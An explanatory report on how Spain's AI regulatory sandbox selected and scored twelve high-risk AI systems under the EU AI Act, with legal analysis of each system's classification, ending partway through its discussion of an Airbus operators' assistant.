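# How Spain chose and tested the high-risk AI systems in its regulatory sandbox

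## The sandbox and the call for applications

Spain's AI regulatory sandbox was a supervised trial in which companies applied the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems to their own products before those rules became binding. Government officials and independent experts advised the companies. The rules come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation opened the call for applications on 20 December 2024, announced twelve selected systems in April 2025 and closed the trial on 12 June 2026. According to its *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), the ministry received 44 applications and 11 systems finished the trial.

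### What makes an AI system high-risk

The AI Act bans a few practices, permits high-risk systems on strict conditions, and places few or no duties on most AI systems. When it launched the call, the Ministry for Digital Transformation (2024) described high-risk systems as those that significantly affect people's safety, health or fundamental rights, and gave credit assessment, border control and biometric identification as examples.

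Many systems are high-risk because of how they are used. Annex III of the Act lists such uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list covers a program that filters job applications because employers use it in hiring, but it doesn't cover very similar software that sorts a company's invoices.

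Other AI systems are high-risk if they are products covered by certain EU safety laws, or safety components of such products, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. For example, software that reads medical scans can itself be a medical device, and a camera system that stops an industrial machine when someone steps too close is a safety component.

Most of the obligations fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The Spanish government wrote the main ones into the decree that founded the sandbox, BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023) (the BOE is Spain's official gazette). Under Article 11 of the decree, a participant works towards:

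- a risk management system for the AI system, documented and maintained
- training, validation and test data that meet set quality criteria
- technical documentation, kept current
- automatic logging of events over the system's life
- enough transparency for deployers, the organisations that use the system under their own authority, to interpret its output
- instructions for use that are complete, correct and understandable
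- human oversight while the system is in use, with an interface suited to it
- an adequate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Providers also need a quality management system and a post-market monitoring plan, which sets out how they will track a system's risks once people are using it.

Several of these requirements depend on words like "adequate" and "sufficiently". The decree sets no accuracy figure for a program that ranks job candidates, for example, and one figure could hardly suit both a recruitment tool and a medical device. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work out an answer, but most firms of ten people can't. The government's stated purpose for the sandbox was to produce guides, tested on real systems, that would help smaller firms in particular.

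The high-risk obligations do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The sandbox closed almost eighteen months before the first of those dates.

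### How Spain came to run a sandbox early

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited setting in which firms work on a product with the authorities. In Spain's sandbox, participants practised complying with new rules and were not exempt from existing ones.

The Spanish government and the European Commission made the idea public in June 2022, when they presented a pilot in Brussels while the AI Act was still a proposal. The European Commission's *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented* (2022) gives a budget of about €4.3 million over roughly three years, drawn from Spain's share of the EU recovery funds. Other member states could follow the pilot or join it. Spain and the Commission planned to start testing in October 2022 and to publish results in the second half of 2023, while Spain held the presidency of the Council of the EU. The call for applications opened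 more than two years after the planned start of testing.

Preparing the legal basis for the sandbox took much of 2023. In May, the ministry then in charge, Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, published a draft decree for public comment. In June, according to the law firm Garrigues, amendments to the EU proposal changed national sandboxes from a recommendation to a requirement for every member state. Spain had started voluntarily, but it would probably have to set up a sandbox anyway. Spain's competition authority, the CNMC (2023), reviewed the draft decree in August. It thought the sandbox would encourage innovation but warned that a poorly designed one could distort markets, and it recommended more concrete criteria for choosing projects.

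In October the ministry opened pre-registration for organisations interested in taking part as providers or users of AI systems, and for specialists offering to join an advisory group. Esmartcity.es reported that registering gave no preference in the later call.

The cabinet approved Royal Decree 817/2023 on 7 November 2023, and it took effect three days later. EU negotiators had not yet agreed on the AI Act, so the drafters used the version that the Council of the EU had adopted in late 2022. They promised to update the participants' technical documents if the negotiations changed anything important. The decree would last at most 36 months, or less if the AI Act became applicable in Spain sooner.

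The ministry issued its call thirteen months later, after the final Act had entered into force in August 2024. It kept the decree as the legal basis but ran the trial against the final Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2). The decree was therefore a poor guide to eligibility. It admits general-purpose AI systems and foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), whereas the call accepted only high-risk systems. The decree's list of high-risk uses is also narrower in places. Its biometrics category covers only remote identification, but officials briefing applicants in January 2025 also included emotion recognition. Under education, they added the monitoring of cheating in exams. Applicants had to rely on the annex to the call, which corresponds to the final Annex III.

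The State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (SEDIA), part of the ministry, ran the trial. It issued the call, selected the participants and supervised the work. The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) supported the evaluation and publishes the resulting guides. The government had approved AESIA's statute in *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (BOE, 2023), well before the AI Act became law. In the preamble, published that September, the government explained that it wanted an agency ready for the duties that the EU proposal assigned to national supervisors. One of the sandbox's aims, which the Ministry for Digital Transformation published with the call, was to build up knowledge of AI supervision that AESIA could reuse.

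### Who could apply, and with what system

SEDIA explained the conditions at an information day on 9 January 2025, two weeks before the original deadline. According to the slides, SEDIA's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025), the call was open to companies, public administrations and other public-sector bodies that were resident in Spain or had an establishment there. A company from elsewhere in the EU could apply if it had an association or some other link with a company resident in Spain. The applicant had to be the system's provider and hold the intellectual property rights in it. The provider could include organisations that used the system or had helped develop it, but they could enter only if the provider did.

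The decree's drafters recognised that a residence condition might conflict with EU law, which prohibits restrictions on the movement of capital between member states. They relied on an exception for public order, security and health. They argued that high-risk systems could affect public order or health in Spain and that, without harmonised EU rules on AI in place, the state could require participants to be within its jurisdiction. The second argument was weaker by December 2024 because the EU had adopted harmonised rules, although the high-risk part did not yet apply. The provision for linked EU companies relaxed the residence condition but did not remove it. The decree also required all communication with SEDIA to be in Spanish, which was a practical hurdle for foreign firms.

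The system itself had to be high-risk, by either route. The call accepted systems for any use listed in Annex III. For regulated products, it accepted systems under only three of the twelve EU product laws named in the decree: the machinery directive, the medical devices regulation and the regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices (tests on samples such as blood). The other nine laws cover products such as toys, lifts, pressure equipment and recreational boats, so the maker of an AI safety component for lifts could not enter by the product route, even though its system might well be high-risk under the Act.

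The decree bars AI systems from the sandbox if they are on the market or in service for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes systems that harmfully change people's behaviour through subliminal techniques or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty, and social scoring that leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or occurs in an unrelated context. It excludes real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, except in narrow cases such as searching for a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack.

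The call also required a system to be on the market or in service already, or to have reached technology readiness level 6. The scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed only the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has been shown to work in real operation. At level 6, developers have demonstrated the technology in conditions close to those of its eventual use. SEDIA wanted systems that could be on sale or in service by the time the post-market monitoring plan began. The ministry's web page incorrectly asked for a level "greater than 6", which would have excluded systems at exactly level 6.

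Each application also had to involve between one and five small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or startups. The ministry reasoned that smaller firms have fewer resources for compliance, so guides tested by such firms would be more useful to them. A startup applying with its own product already met this condition, but a public administration or large company that had built a system alone had to find an SME or startup to join it during an application period that included Christmas.

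### The papers, the terms and the deadline

Applicants filed a form through the ministry's electronic office and attached up to five kinds of document.

| Document | Who needed it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signed technical report | Every applicant | Describes the provider and the system |
| Intellectual property declaration | Every applicant | Confirms that the provider holds the rights to the system |
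| Data protection declaration | Applicants whose system handles personal data | Confirms compliance with data protection law |
| Favourable report on sector law | Applicants under sector-specific rules, where needed | Shows that the system complies with those rules |
| Collaboration commitment | Applicants with partner organisations | Binds both sides to take part, with both signatures |

The technical report required the most work. Under the decree, the provider had to describe the system's purpose, how it works and the techniques behind its design, and explain why it counts as high-risk. It also had to estimate how many people the system affects, name any other EU countries where it planned to introduce it, and say what remained to be done before full operation. If sector-specific law already required an assessment, the provider attached the certificate or, for a system not yet on the market,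 a plan for obtaining it. Much of this overlaps with the documentation that the AI Act requires, so a provider that had started preparing for the Act had already done some of the work. SEDIA scored the quality of the report as well as the system it described.

The data protection declaration was a signed statement with little detail, but SEDIA could ask for supporting evidence, such as a risk analysis, an impact assessment or the procedure for handling security breaches. An applicant who left something out had to supply it within ten days, or SEDIA would treat the application as withdrawn.

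Entry was free, and participants received no payment. They got advice, training and draft guides, and those who finished would receive a certificate of participation and an evaluation report. They supplied their own staff time and remained liable for any damage their system caused through negligence or a breach of the rules. They could ask to withdraw if they had good reason, without compensation.

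Taking part did not exempt providers from other laws. A medical device that was not yet on sale still had to pass its ordinary conformity assessment, the official check that a product meets the rules for its sector. The CNMC had said in 2023 that participants would not be exempt from competition law either. The ministry also warned that taking part did not count as passing a conformity assessment under the AI Act. Providers could gain experience and perhaps reputation, but the call included no estimate of the working hours required.

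The decree allows at most twenty working days for applications, and the window for the twelve available places ran from 23 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. SEDIA had belonged to the economy ministry, and its slides still directed applicants to that ministry's electronic office. Filing broke down while the administration was moving the transferred units to the new ministry's system, and nobody could submit an application from 14 to 17 January.

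Spanish administrative law lets an authority extend a deadline after a technical failure of this kind if the deadline has not passed. The secretary of state, María González Veracruz, signed the extension on 20 January, three days before the original deadline. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Resolución sobre ampliación del plazo para la presentación de solicitudes* (2025) moved the closing date to 30 January, which gave applicants seven more days to make up for the four they had lost.

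## How applications were scored and chosen

SEDIA took three months from the closing date to choose twelve participants. It had applicants correct their documents, rejected systems that did not fit the call, scored the rest out of 100 and chose the two highest-scoring systems in each sector. It published a proposal on 3 April 2025, allowed ten working days for objections and published the final resolution on 30 April.

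Spain assessed 41 applications and refused 29. Nine did not show that the system was high-risk. Eleven fell below a minimum score, and the system in one of those was also too immature. Eight lost to better systems in their sector. The last application was for a second system from a provider that already had a place.

### Correcting the papers

On 7 February, SEDIA listed 22 applications, half of the total, that had faulty documents, and gave the applicants ten working days to correct them (Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial, 2025). Eighteen of the 22 applications needed changes to the technical report. Airbus and Adevinta, which runs the job site InfoJobs, each had four documents to correct.

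Nine of the twelve eventual participants first submitted incomplete applications, then fixed the paperwork in two weeks. SEDIA would have lost all nine if it had rejected incomplete applications outright.

Only 41 of the 44 applications appear in the later resolutions. SEDIA (2025) explained why in a notice of 6 March. Two of the missing three were duplicates. Quanta of Meaning had applied twice with its system TruthTalker, and Tinámica had applied twice with SAJIA-CV, which helps select job candidates from their CVs. SEDIA kept one application from each. It rejected the third application, for a system called AGEdigit@l, because the applicant, a state body called the Instituto Nacional de Administración Pública, was not the provider of an AI system.

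### The high-risk test

A SEDIA unit, the Subdirectorate-General for the Promotion and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence, assessed the remaining 41 with AESIA's support. It began with a pass-or-fail test: the application and the technical report had to fit the purpose of the call. SEDIA's *Propuesta de resolución de la convocatoria para el acceso al entorno controlado* (2025), the proposal of 3 April, gives the reason for each refusal as a numbered code. Nine applications failed because their papers did not show that the system was high-risk, and they received no score:

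- EarthScan (Mitiga Solutions) and CryptoX SMA Copilot (Inixa), under critical infrastructure
- CapibaraGPT (Anachroni) and DiverseAI (Metric Salad), under machinery
- SMOWL (Smiley Owl Tech), under education
- DEMETRA (Findspo), under migration and asylum, which SEDIA also found too immature
- TruthTalker (Quanta of Meaning), under justice and democratic processes
- IA SELECT (LKS), under employment
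- GPTADVISOR (GPT Advisor), under access to services

SEDIA's stated reason for refusing SMOWL was that the documents Smiley Owl Tech submitted did not show the system to be high-risk. The refusal is surprising because SMOWL monitors people taking exams, a use that Annex III lists and that SEDIA had named on its January slides. The stated reason leaves open whether the AI Act covers SMOWL.

The definition that SEDIA applied may explain some of this. The code refers to Article 3 of the 2023 decree, not to the AI Act. Under that article, as BOE published it, a system with a listed use is high-risk only if its output is relevant to the action or decision that follows, so that it could create a significant risk. An application could have failed this test if its technical report stressed that teachers make the final decision about cheating. An assessor who kept to the decree's narrower list of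 high-risk uses might also have rejected any exam monitor. The code does not show whether either happened.

SEDIA sent some applications back for correction in February, but not SMOWL's, and Smiley Owl Tech did not file a valid objection in April. Anyone running a similar selection could apply the high-risk test before the correction stage, so that a provider can improve an explanation that lacks detail.

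### The seven criteria

SEDIA scored the other 32 applications on seven criteria. The decree listed what to assess and left the weights to the call.

| Criterion | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation or technological complexity | 20 | 10 |
| Social, business or public-interest impact | 30 | 15 |
| Explainability and transparency of the algorithm | 5 | none |
| Alignment with the Digital Rights Charter | 5 | none |
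| Maturity of the system | 5 | none |
| Quality of the technical report | 10 | none |
| Type of entities taking part | 25 | none |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The Digital Rights Charter is a Spanish government document on people's rights in the digital world. "Type of entities" covers the involvement of SMEs, startups, deployers and development partners.

The participating entities therefore counted five times as much as the algorithm's explainability. An application would have passed with full marks for its entities (25 points) and half marks for innovation and impact (25 points together), even if it scored zero for explainability, digital rights, maturity and the report.

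The low weight for explainability is defensible, because participants were going to work on transparency during the trial and officials would have learned less from a system that was already easy to explain. The 25 points for entities are harder to justify, because every application already had to include an SME or startup. Large companies could still do well, and Adevinta had the third-highest score. SEDIA published only total scores, so outsiders cannot work out how many places the entity points decided.

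Eleven applications missed at least one minimum. BIAlert Sepsis, a medical system, fell 0.225 points short of the required total. Two others, the medical system AItheroscope and a triage tool for social services, had totals above 50 but too few points for innovation.

The minimum scores alone may have kept out only one application, Lecture, an AI environment for education that scored 39.725 points. Nine of the eleven applications that fell short of the minimums were in sectors where two better systems had qualified, so they would have lost anyway. Lecture and the asylum system ALIA-Asilo were each the only scored application in their sector, but SEDIA also judged ALIA-Asilo too immature.

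### Two places in each sector

Twenty-one systems met all the minimums and competed for twelve places. According to the January slides, SEDIA would give priority to diversity across nine sectors. SEDIA applied this priority in its final resolution, *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), by admitting the two best-scoring systems in each sector.

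| Sector | Assessed | Met all minimums | Selected providers and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to services and benefits | 5 | 3 | Dedomena 77.00; FCITICG, a Galician research foundation, 65.45 |
| Biometrics | 4 | 3 | Veridas 78.85; Herta Security 72.13 |
| Employment | 4 | 3 | Adevinta 77.08; Shakers 53.98 |
| Critical infrastructure | 6 | 3 | Imotion Analytics 81.50; Loradix 71.08 |
| Machinery | 3 | 1 | Airbus 63.33 |
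| Medical devices | 14 | 8 | Tucuvi 69.60; Bit&Brain 68.20; Made of Genes 60.45 |
| Education and training | 2 | 0 | none |
| Migration and asylum | 2 | 0 | none |
| Law, justice and democratic processes | 1 | 0 | none |

The rule of two places per sector filled eleven of SEDIA's twelve places, because three of the nine sectors had no qualifying system and machinery had only one. If every sector had filled both its places, SEDIA would have needed 18. It gave the twelfth place to Made of Genes, which had the best system under the EU regulation on in vitro diagnostics, citing the decree's call for varied types of high-risk system.

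SEDIA scored and refused twenty other applications. In the last column, "innovation", "impact" and "total" mean that the application missed that minimum.

| Provider and system | Sector | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galician Health Service, IA GEN | Medical devices | 67.465 | Outranked |
| Herta Security, BioObserver | Biometrics | 60.99 | Provider's second system |
| Horus ML, AItheroscope | Medical devices | 59.715 | Innovation |
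| CTIC, TrustEnergy | Critical infrastructure | 57.765 | Outranked |
| Fundación 29 de Febrero, DxGPT | Medical devices | 57.45 | Outranked |
| Irisbond, DCLSense | Medical devices | 57.375 | Outranked |
| Banco de Sabadell, financial vulnerability model | Access to services | 56.68 | Outranked |
| Spotlab, MultiplexAI | Medical devices | 55.75 | Outranked |
| Teckel Medical, Mediktor | Medical devices | 53.45 | Outranked |
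| Virtual Desk, social services triage | Access to services | 53.315 | Innovation |
| Tinámica, SAJIA-CV | Employment | 50.925 | Outranked |
| Asociación para el Desarrollo de la Ingeniería del Conocimiento, BIAlert Sepsis | Medical devices | 49.775 | Total |
| Senior Lingua, Senior Lingua | Biometrics | 49.545 | Innovation, total |
| Ubikare, NAIHA | Medical devices | 46.375 | Total |
| Microhealth, haemophilia system | Medical devices | 45.79 | Innovation, impact, total |
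| Advanced Marker Discovery, PREVECOL | Medical devices | 43.73 | Innovation, total |
| AIR Institute, AIR Genomics | Medical devices | 41.40 | Impact, total |
| One Million Bot, voice system for port logistics | Critical infrastructure | 40.59 | Innovation, impact, total |
| EDT Partners, Lecture | Education | 39.725 | Innovation, impact, total |
| Ecode Fundación, ALIA-Asilo | Migration and asylum | 30.75 | Innovation, impact, total; too immature |

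Herta Security entered two biometric systems, but the decree allows each provider only one place, so SEDIA admitted the higher-scoring one. The other, BioObserver, came third in its sector, so the two-per-sector rule would also have excluded it.

### What the sector rule changed

The sector rule hurt the Galician Health Service most. It had applied with a generative AI system that searches and analyses medical records, and received the ninth-highest score, 67.465 points. SEDIA refused the application because Tucuvi and Bit&Brain had scored higher in medical devices, Bit&Brain by only 0.735 points. Applicants with lower scores were admitted, including Made of Genes, with 60.45 points, and Shakers, which matches freelancers with company projects, with 53.98.

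If SEDIA had ignored sectors and ranked the qualifying systems by score, with one per provider, eleven of the twelve participants would have been the same. The Galician Health Service would have replaced Shakers, which was 18th in that ranking. If SEDIA had kept two places per sector but given the twelfth place to the next best score, Shakers would have stayed and the Health Service would have replaced Made of Genes.

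The diversity rule changed one place out of twelve. The Ministry for Digital Transformation explained in its press release on the proposal, *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025), that a more diverse group would help it understand what the AI Act means in each high-risk sector. This suits a sandbox that was meant to produce guides for all of them. Ranking by score alone would have given medical devices four places and employment one. With InfoJobs as the only recruitment system, officials would have struggled to tell the general problems of recruitment software from those of a single company. A second recruitment system was probably more useful to them than a fourth medical one, even though it scored 13 points lower.

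The place for Made of Genes is easier to challenge, although the gap in points was smaller. Without it, no participant would have worked under the in vitro diagnostics regulation, one of the call's three product laws. But in the January slides, medical devices were a single sector for the purpose of diversity, so applicants could not have learned from them that diagnostic systems would be considered separately. The same article of the decree also calls for variety in the type of provider. SEDIA chose eleven companies and one foundation, so a public health service had a good claim to the last place.

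Such a rule cannot help a sector with no qualifying applications. Education, migration and justice drew five applications in total, and none was selected. SMOWL, DEMETRA and TruthTalker failed the high-risk test, while Lecture and ALIA-Asilo scored below the minimums for innovation, impact and the total. Because SEDIA had merged law enforcement and justice into one sector, four of the eight areas in Annex III had no participant. AI systems in these areas can affect a person's schooling, asylum claim or criminal case. An organiser who wanted to cover them would probably have to look for suitable providers before opening the call, because five applications leave little choice.

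### Objections and the final resolution

The minister, Óscar López, announced the twelve systems at a press event on 3 April, the day SEDIA published the proposal. The selection was still provisional and gave the twelve no right to a place.

Two refused applicants objected, Findspo on 6 April and Ubikare on 11 April. SEDIA rejected both objections without publishing its reasons. Ubikare had little chance of gaining a place because its home-care system, NAIHA, needed 3.6 more points to reach the minimum total and almost 22 more to match Bit&Brain's score. Findspo had a better chance, at least in theory. If it had shown that its system, DEMETRA, was high-risk and mature enough, and DEMETRA had then met the minimum scores, it would have been the only qualifying system in migration. The sector rule would then have filled all twelve places, leaving none for Made of Genes.

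Ponce Solé (2026), in *Análisis jurídico de los entornos de pruebas regulatorios (sandboxes) existentes en España*, a legal study of Spanish sandboxes in general, counts distorted competition and a lack of transparency among their risks. SEDIA was fairly open about this selection, naming every refused applicant and publishing the total scores, so anyone can check the ranking. But it did not publish the marks for each criterion or its answers to the objections, so outsiders cannot check the scoring itself.

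The secretary of state signed the final resolution on 24 April, with the same scores and the same twelve systems as the proposal. The Ministry for Digital Transformation published it on 30 April. Refused applicants then had one month to ask SEDIA to reconsider, or two months to go to court.

SEDIA missed its own deadline of 66 working days from the publication of the call on 20 December 2024. Excluding weekends and public holidays in Madrid, that period ended on about 27 March 2025. The proposal came on the 71st working day, and the resolution was published on about the 88th. The January extension does not explain the delay, because it applied only to the submission of applications. Even if its five working days were added, the deadline would have been 3 April, the day of the proposal, and the resolution was published after that.

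## The twelve selected systems and why they count as high-risk

Seven of the twelve systems are high-risk on a fairly plain reading of the AI Act: those of Dedomena, Herta, Adevinta, Shakers, Tucuvi, Bit&Brain and Made of Genes. The systems of Imotion Analytics and the Galician research foundation FCITICG may or may not be high-risk, depending on details that SEDIA did not publish. The systems of Veridas, Loradix and Airbus are probably not high-risk. These classifications are interpretations of the Act, because SEDIA's resolutions gave a sector and a score for each selected system but no legal reasoning.

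The table is based on the descriptions that the Ministry for Digital Transformation published in April 2025. The last column is inferred from each system's use.

| Provider and system | What it takes in | What it puts out | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedomena, credit scoring | A person's bank transactions | Credit rating, solvency and risk of default | People who apply for credit |
| FCITICG, 112 transcription | Emergency communications at Galicia's 112 centre | Processed transcripts | Callers and the people they call about |
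| Veridas, Age Verification | Biometric data from a buyer at a vending machine | Whether the buyer is old enough | Buyers of tobacco and, in future, perhaps vapes |
| Herta, BioSurveillance | Video of crowds | Identities of people it recognises | Everyone on camera |
| Adevinta, InfoJobs ranking | CVs and the requirements of a vacancy | Applicants ranked by how well they match | Job applicants |
| Shakers, AI Matchmaker | Data on freelancers and company projects | Recommended matches | Freelancers |
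| Imotion Analytics, GuardianMobility AI | Live monitoring data from transport sites | Early warnings of incidents and anomalies | Travellers and staff |
| Loradix, AI cybersecurity | Outside data passing to and from a remote-management system for electricity distribution | Control of that data flow | Electricity customers |
| Airbus, operators' assistant | A question and a chosen document of operating instructions | An answer | Operators |
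| Bit&Brain, CL@UDIA | Data from devices that people wear at home | Help with treating and preventing sleep problems | People who sleep badly |
| Tucuvi, Health Manager | Patients' answers on the phone | Clinical monitoring | Patients |
| Made of Genes, MoGIA-MetCare | Medical history, laboratory results and genetic markers | Personal risk of diseases such as diabetes | People who take the tests |

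### The Commission's draft guidelines

The most detailed guidance on classification, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), was published on 19 May 2026, a year after the selection. It gives examples of systems that do and do not qualify as high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it expects national supervisors to follow them. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the privacy software company Secure Privacy. In April 2025 SEDIA had none of these examples, but it did have the Act and its recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which legislators explain what they meant.

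For the uses listed in Annex III, a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends. The European Commission explains that leaving the final decision to a person does not change the classification, because human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems. A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if its system does only one of four limited things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, check past decisions for patterns, or prepare for an assessment. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their finances, health or performance at work.

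### Credit scores and emergency calls

Dedomena's system is clearly high-risk. Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, unless the purpose is to detect financial fraud. Dedomena's system estimates from bank transactions whether a person will repay. This is also profiling, which rules out the exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. The European Commission counts a scoring system as high-risk even when another company uses the scores, so the system would still qualify if a bank made the loan decision. It would fall outside the list if it scored only companies, or if a bank used it only to monitor loans it had already granted.

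The Galician system is much harder to place. Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them. It does not mention transcription. The European Commission gives two examples that are close together:

- A system transcribes unclear calls and picks out relevant keywords, so that the call-taker need not ask a panicking caller to repeat things. It is not high-risk.
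- A system transcribes calls as they happen, compares them with past calls and listens for keywords that might indicate a medical emergency. It is high-risk, because it helps the call-taker to classify the call by severity.

Both systems produce a transcript and look for keywords. The difference is whether the software also shows the call-taker an assessment of how serious the call is. FCITICG's system "processes" the transcription, according to its official name, but the ministry did not explain what that involves. The system is on the high-risk list if it marks calls as urgent, even though the call-taker still decides, but probably not if it only highlights addresses.

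The name also refers to the centre's "emergency communications", which might include messages between the centre and ambulance crews. Annex III covers calls from the public, so a system that handled only those messages would probably not count as high-risk unless it influenced dispatching.

The Commission's distinction is workable, but it depends more on the system's function than on the danger to the caller. A transcript with the wrong street name can delay an ambulance as much as a wrong urgency label can. FCITICG had good reason to test the system's accuracy and human oversight whether or not it counted as high-risk.

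### Facial recognition and age checks

Herta's BioSurveillance recognises several people's faces at once in crowded, changing environments. Annex III lists remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A system that films a crowd and checks the faces against a watchlist fits this definition.

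Article 5 of the Act prohibits some uses of the same technology. Police may not use real-time remote identification in publicly accessible places, with narrow exceptions such as finding suspects in certain serious crimes. The legal status of Herta's software therefore depends on how the customer uses it, as these cases based on the European Commission's draft show.

| Use of facial recognition | Status under the AI Act |
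|---|---|
| Police scan live video of a public square for anyone of interest | Prohibited |
| Police search live video for a missing child | High-risk, under an exception to the prohibition |
| Police search recorded video for the movements of a known robbery suspect | High-risk, and police need authorisation from a judge or a comparable authority |
| Police scan recorded video of a demonstration with no suspect in mind | Not allowed under Article 26 |
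| A stadium compares recorded faces with a database after an incident | High-risk |
| Visitors step up to a camera at a stadium gate | Not remote identification |

High-risk status does not make a use lawful. A stadium would also need a legal basis under data protection law, and a member state can pass stricter rules on police searches of recorded video. The sandbox decree excluded the prohibited police use, so Herta could take part only with a system for the other purposes.

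Veridas had the second-highest score of all the applicants, yet its age check is probably not high-risk. Sorting buyers into age groups by their faces is biometric categorisation under the Act's general definition. But Annex III covers only categorisation by "sensitive or protected" characteristics, and recital 54 links these to Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation. That article covers ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, among other things, but not age. A European Commission draft places age estimation outside the high-risk list and gives tobacco vending machines as an example. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the draft the same way and finds its position unsurprising.

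Someone who read only the annex could still reasonably call age a protected characteristic, because EU law prohibits age discrimination at work. SEDIA may have taken that view before the Commission published its draft, although recital 54 already counted against it. Veridas would not gain much by describing the product differently. If the machine compared the buyer's face with the photo on an identity card, that would be biometric verification, which Annex III expressly excludes.

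It seems odd that Veridas was chosen and SMOWL, the exam monitor, was refused, because Annex III lists SMOWL's use but not Veridas's. The two technical reports might explain the difference, but SEDIA has published neither.

### Job applicants and freelancers

Adevinta's InfoJobs system, "How you Match", is as clearly high-risk as Dedomena's credit scores. It calculates how well each CV fits a vacancy's requirements and ranks the applicants. Annex III covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

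The European Commission describes almost the same product, a tool that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a list, such as the top five candidates. Recruiters can ignore the list, but the tool is still high-risk because it influences who advances. A recruiter with 200 applications may never open the lowest-ranked one, even if nobody has formally rejected it.

Whether a tool counts as high-risk depends partly on who receives the result. The Commission excludes tools that job seekers use for themselves, such as one that ranks vacancies and shows the ranking only to the candidate. If InfoJobs showed the result of its calculation only to the candidate, the system would probably not be high-risk, even if the mathematics were identical.

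Shakers recommends matches between freelancers and company projects. Annex III covers access to self-employment as well as employment. The European Commission treats a platform as high-risk if it ranks self-employed service providers and so determines which ones customers see, because the ranking can decide who gets work. Shakers's system is very similar. A tool that compared written bids without judging the bidders could fall outside Annex III, but Shakers matches people to projects.

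### Transport and electricity

For critical infrastructure, Annex III covers only safety components used in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission also requires that the system directly protect the infrastructure against events that could injure people or damage property, and that a member state has identified its operator as critical under the EU's 2022 directive on critical entities. Tools that only inform staff or improve efficiency do not qualify.

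Imotion Analytics, which had the highest score in the selection, makes GuardianMobility AI. The system monitors transport infrastructure for early signs of trouble with vehicles, crowds and "strategic spaces". Road traffic is the only form of transport covered by this part of Annex III. A version for railway stations or airports would need another legal ground, such as EU rail or aviation law, and the call did not accept systems under those laws. The ministry gave the system's purposes as optimisation and *seguridad*, which can mean either safety or security in Spanish, so its description doesn't establish whether the system falls under this part of Annex III.

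The European Commission's examples include both high-risk and non-high-risk systems even for roads. A system that spots vehicles too heavy for a vulnerable bridge is high-risk, because a missed vehicle could lead to a collapse. A platform that analyses traffic flow without triggering any change in traffic management is not high-risk. A tool that warns an electricity control centre of likely faults is also not high-risk if it is one precaution among several. Imotion could use the electricity example to argue that GuardianMobility is not high-risk if the system only added to the warnings that a control room already received. That argument would be much weaker if a tunnel operator relied on the system to detect a fire.

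Loradix's cybersecurity tool controls data that comes from outside the electricity system and travels to and from the system a distributor uses to manage its equipment remotely. An attack through this route could be serious, and electricity supply is on the list. However, recital 55 of the Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission applies this exclusion to a tool that monitors traffic on a power grid's communication networks, detects suspicious patterns and alerts security staff, which is very close to what Loradix offers.

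To qualify, Loradix would have to show that its system also has a direct safety role, for example by shutting down equipment that is about to overheat. Nothing in the ministry's description suggests that it does. The exclusion does not cover every cybersecurity component. In its chapter on regulated products, the European Commission accepts that such a component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people. Similar software could therefore be high-risk in a lift but not in an electricity network. Recital 55 was in the Act before the call opened, so SEDIA could have taken it into account.

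### The Airbus assistant

Airbus built a web application on Google's cloud service and Gemini model. An operator selects a document of standard operating instructions and asks a question, and the model answers from that document. SEDIA admitted the application to the sandbox under the machinery category.

At the time of the selection, the Act defined a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. The product must also be one that requires outside assessment. Airbus's assistant does not clearly meet either condition, because it is a separate web application for finding information, and the ministry's description does not mention any machine.

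The best argument for classifying Airbus's assistant as high-risk is that a wrong answer could lead an operator to do something dangerous. The European Commission accepts that a system with no safety purpose can qualify because of the effects of its failure, and gives the example of AI that controls lift doors. But that AI moves the doors itself, while Airbus's assistant gives text to a trained person, who can check it against the document. Counting every source of instructions as a safety component would also include a search engine for manuals.

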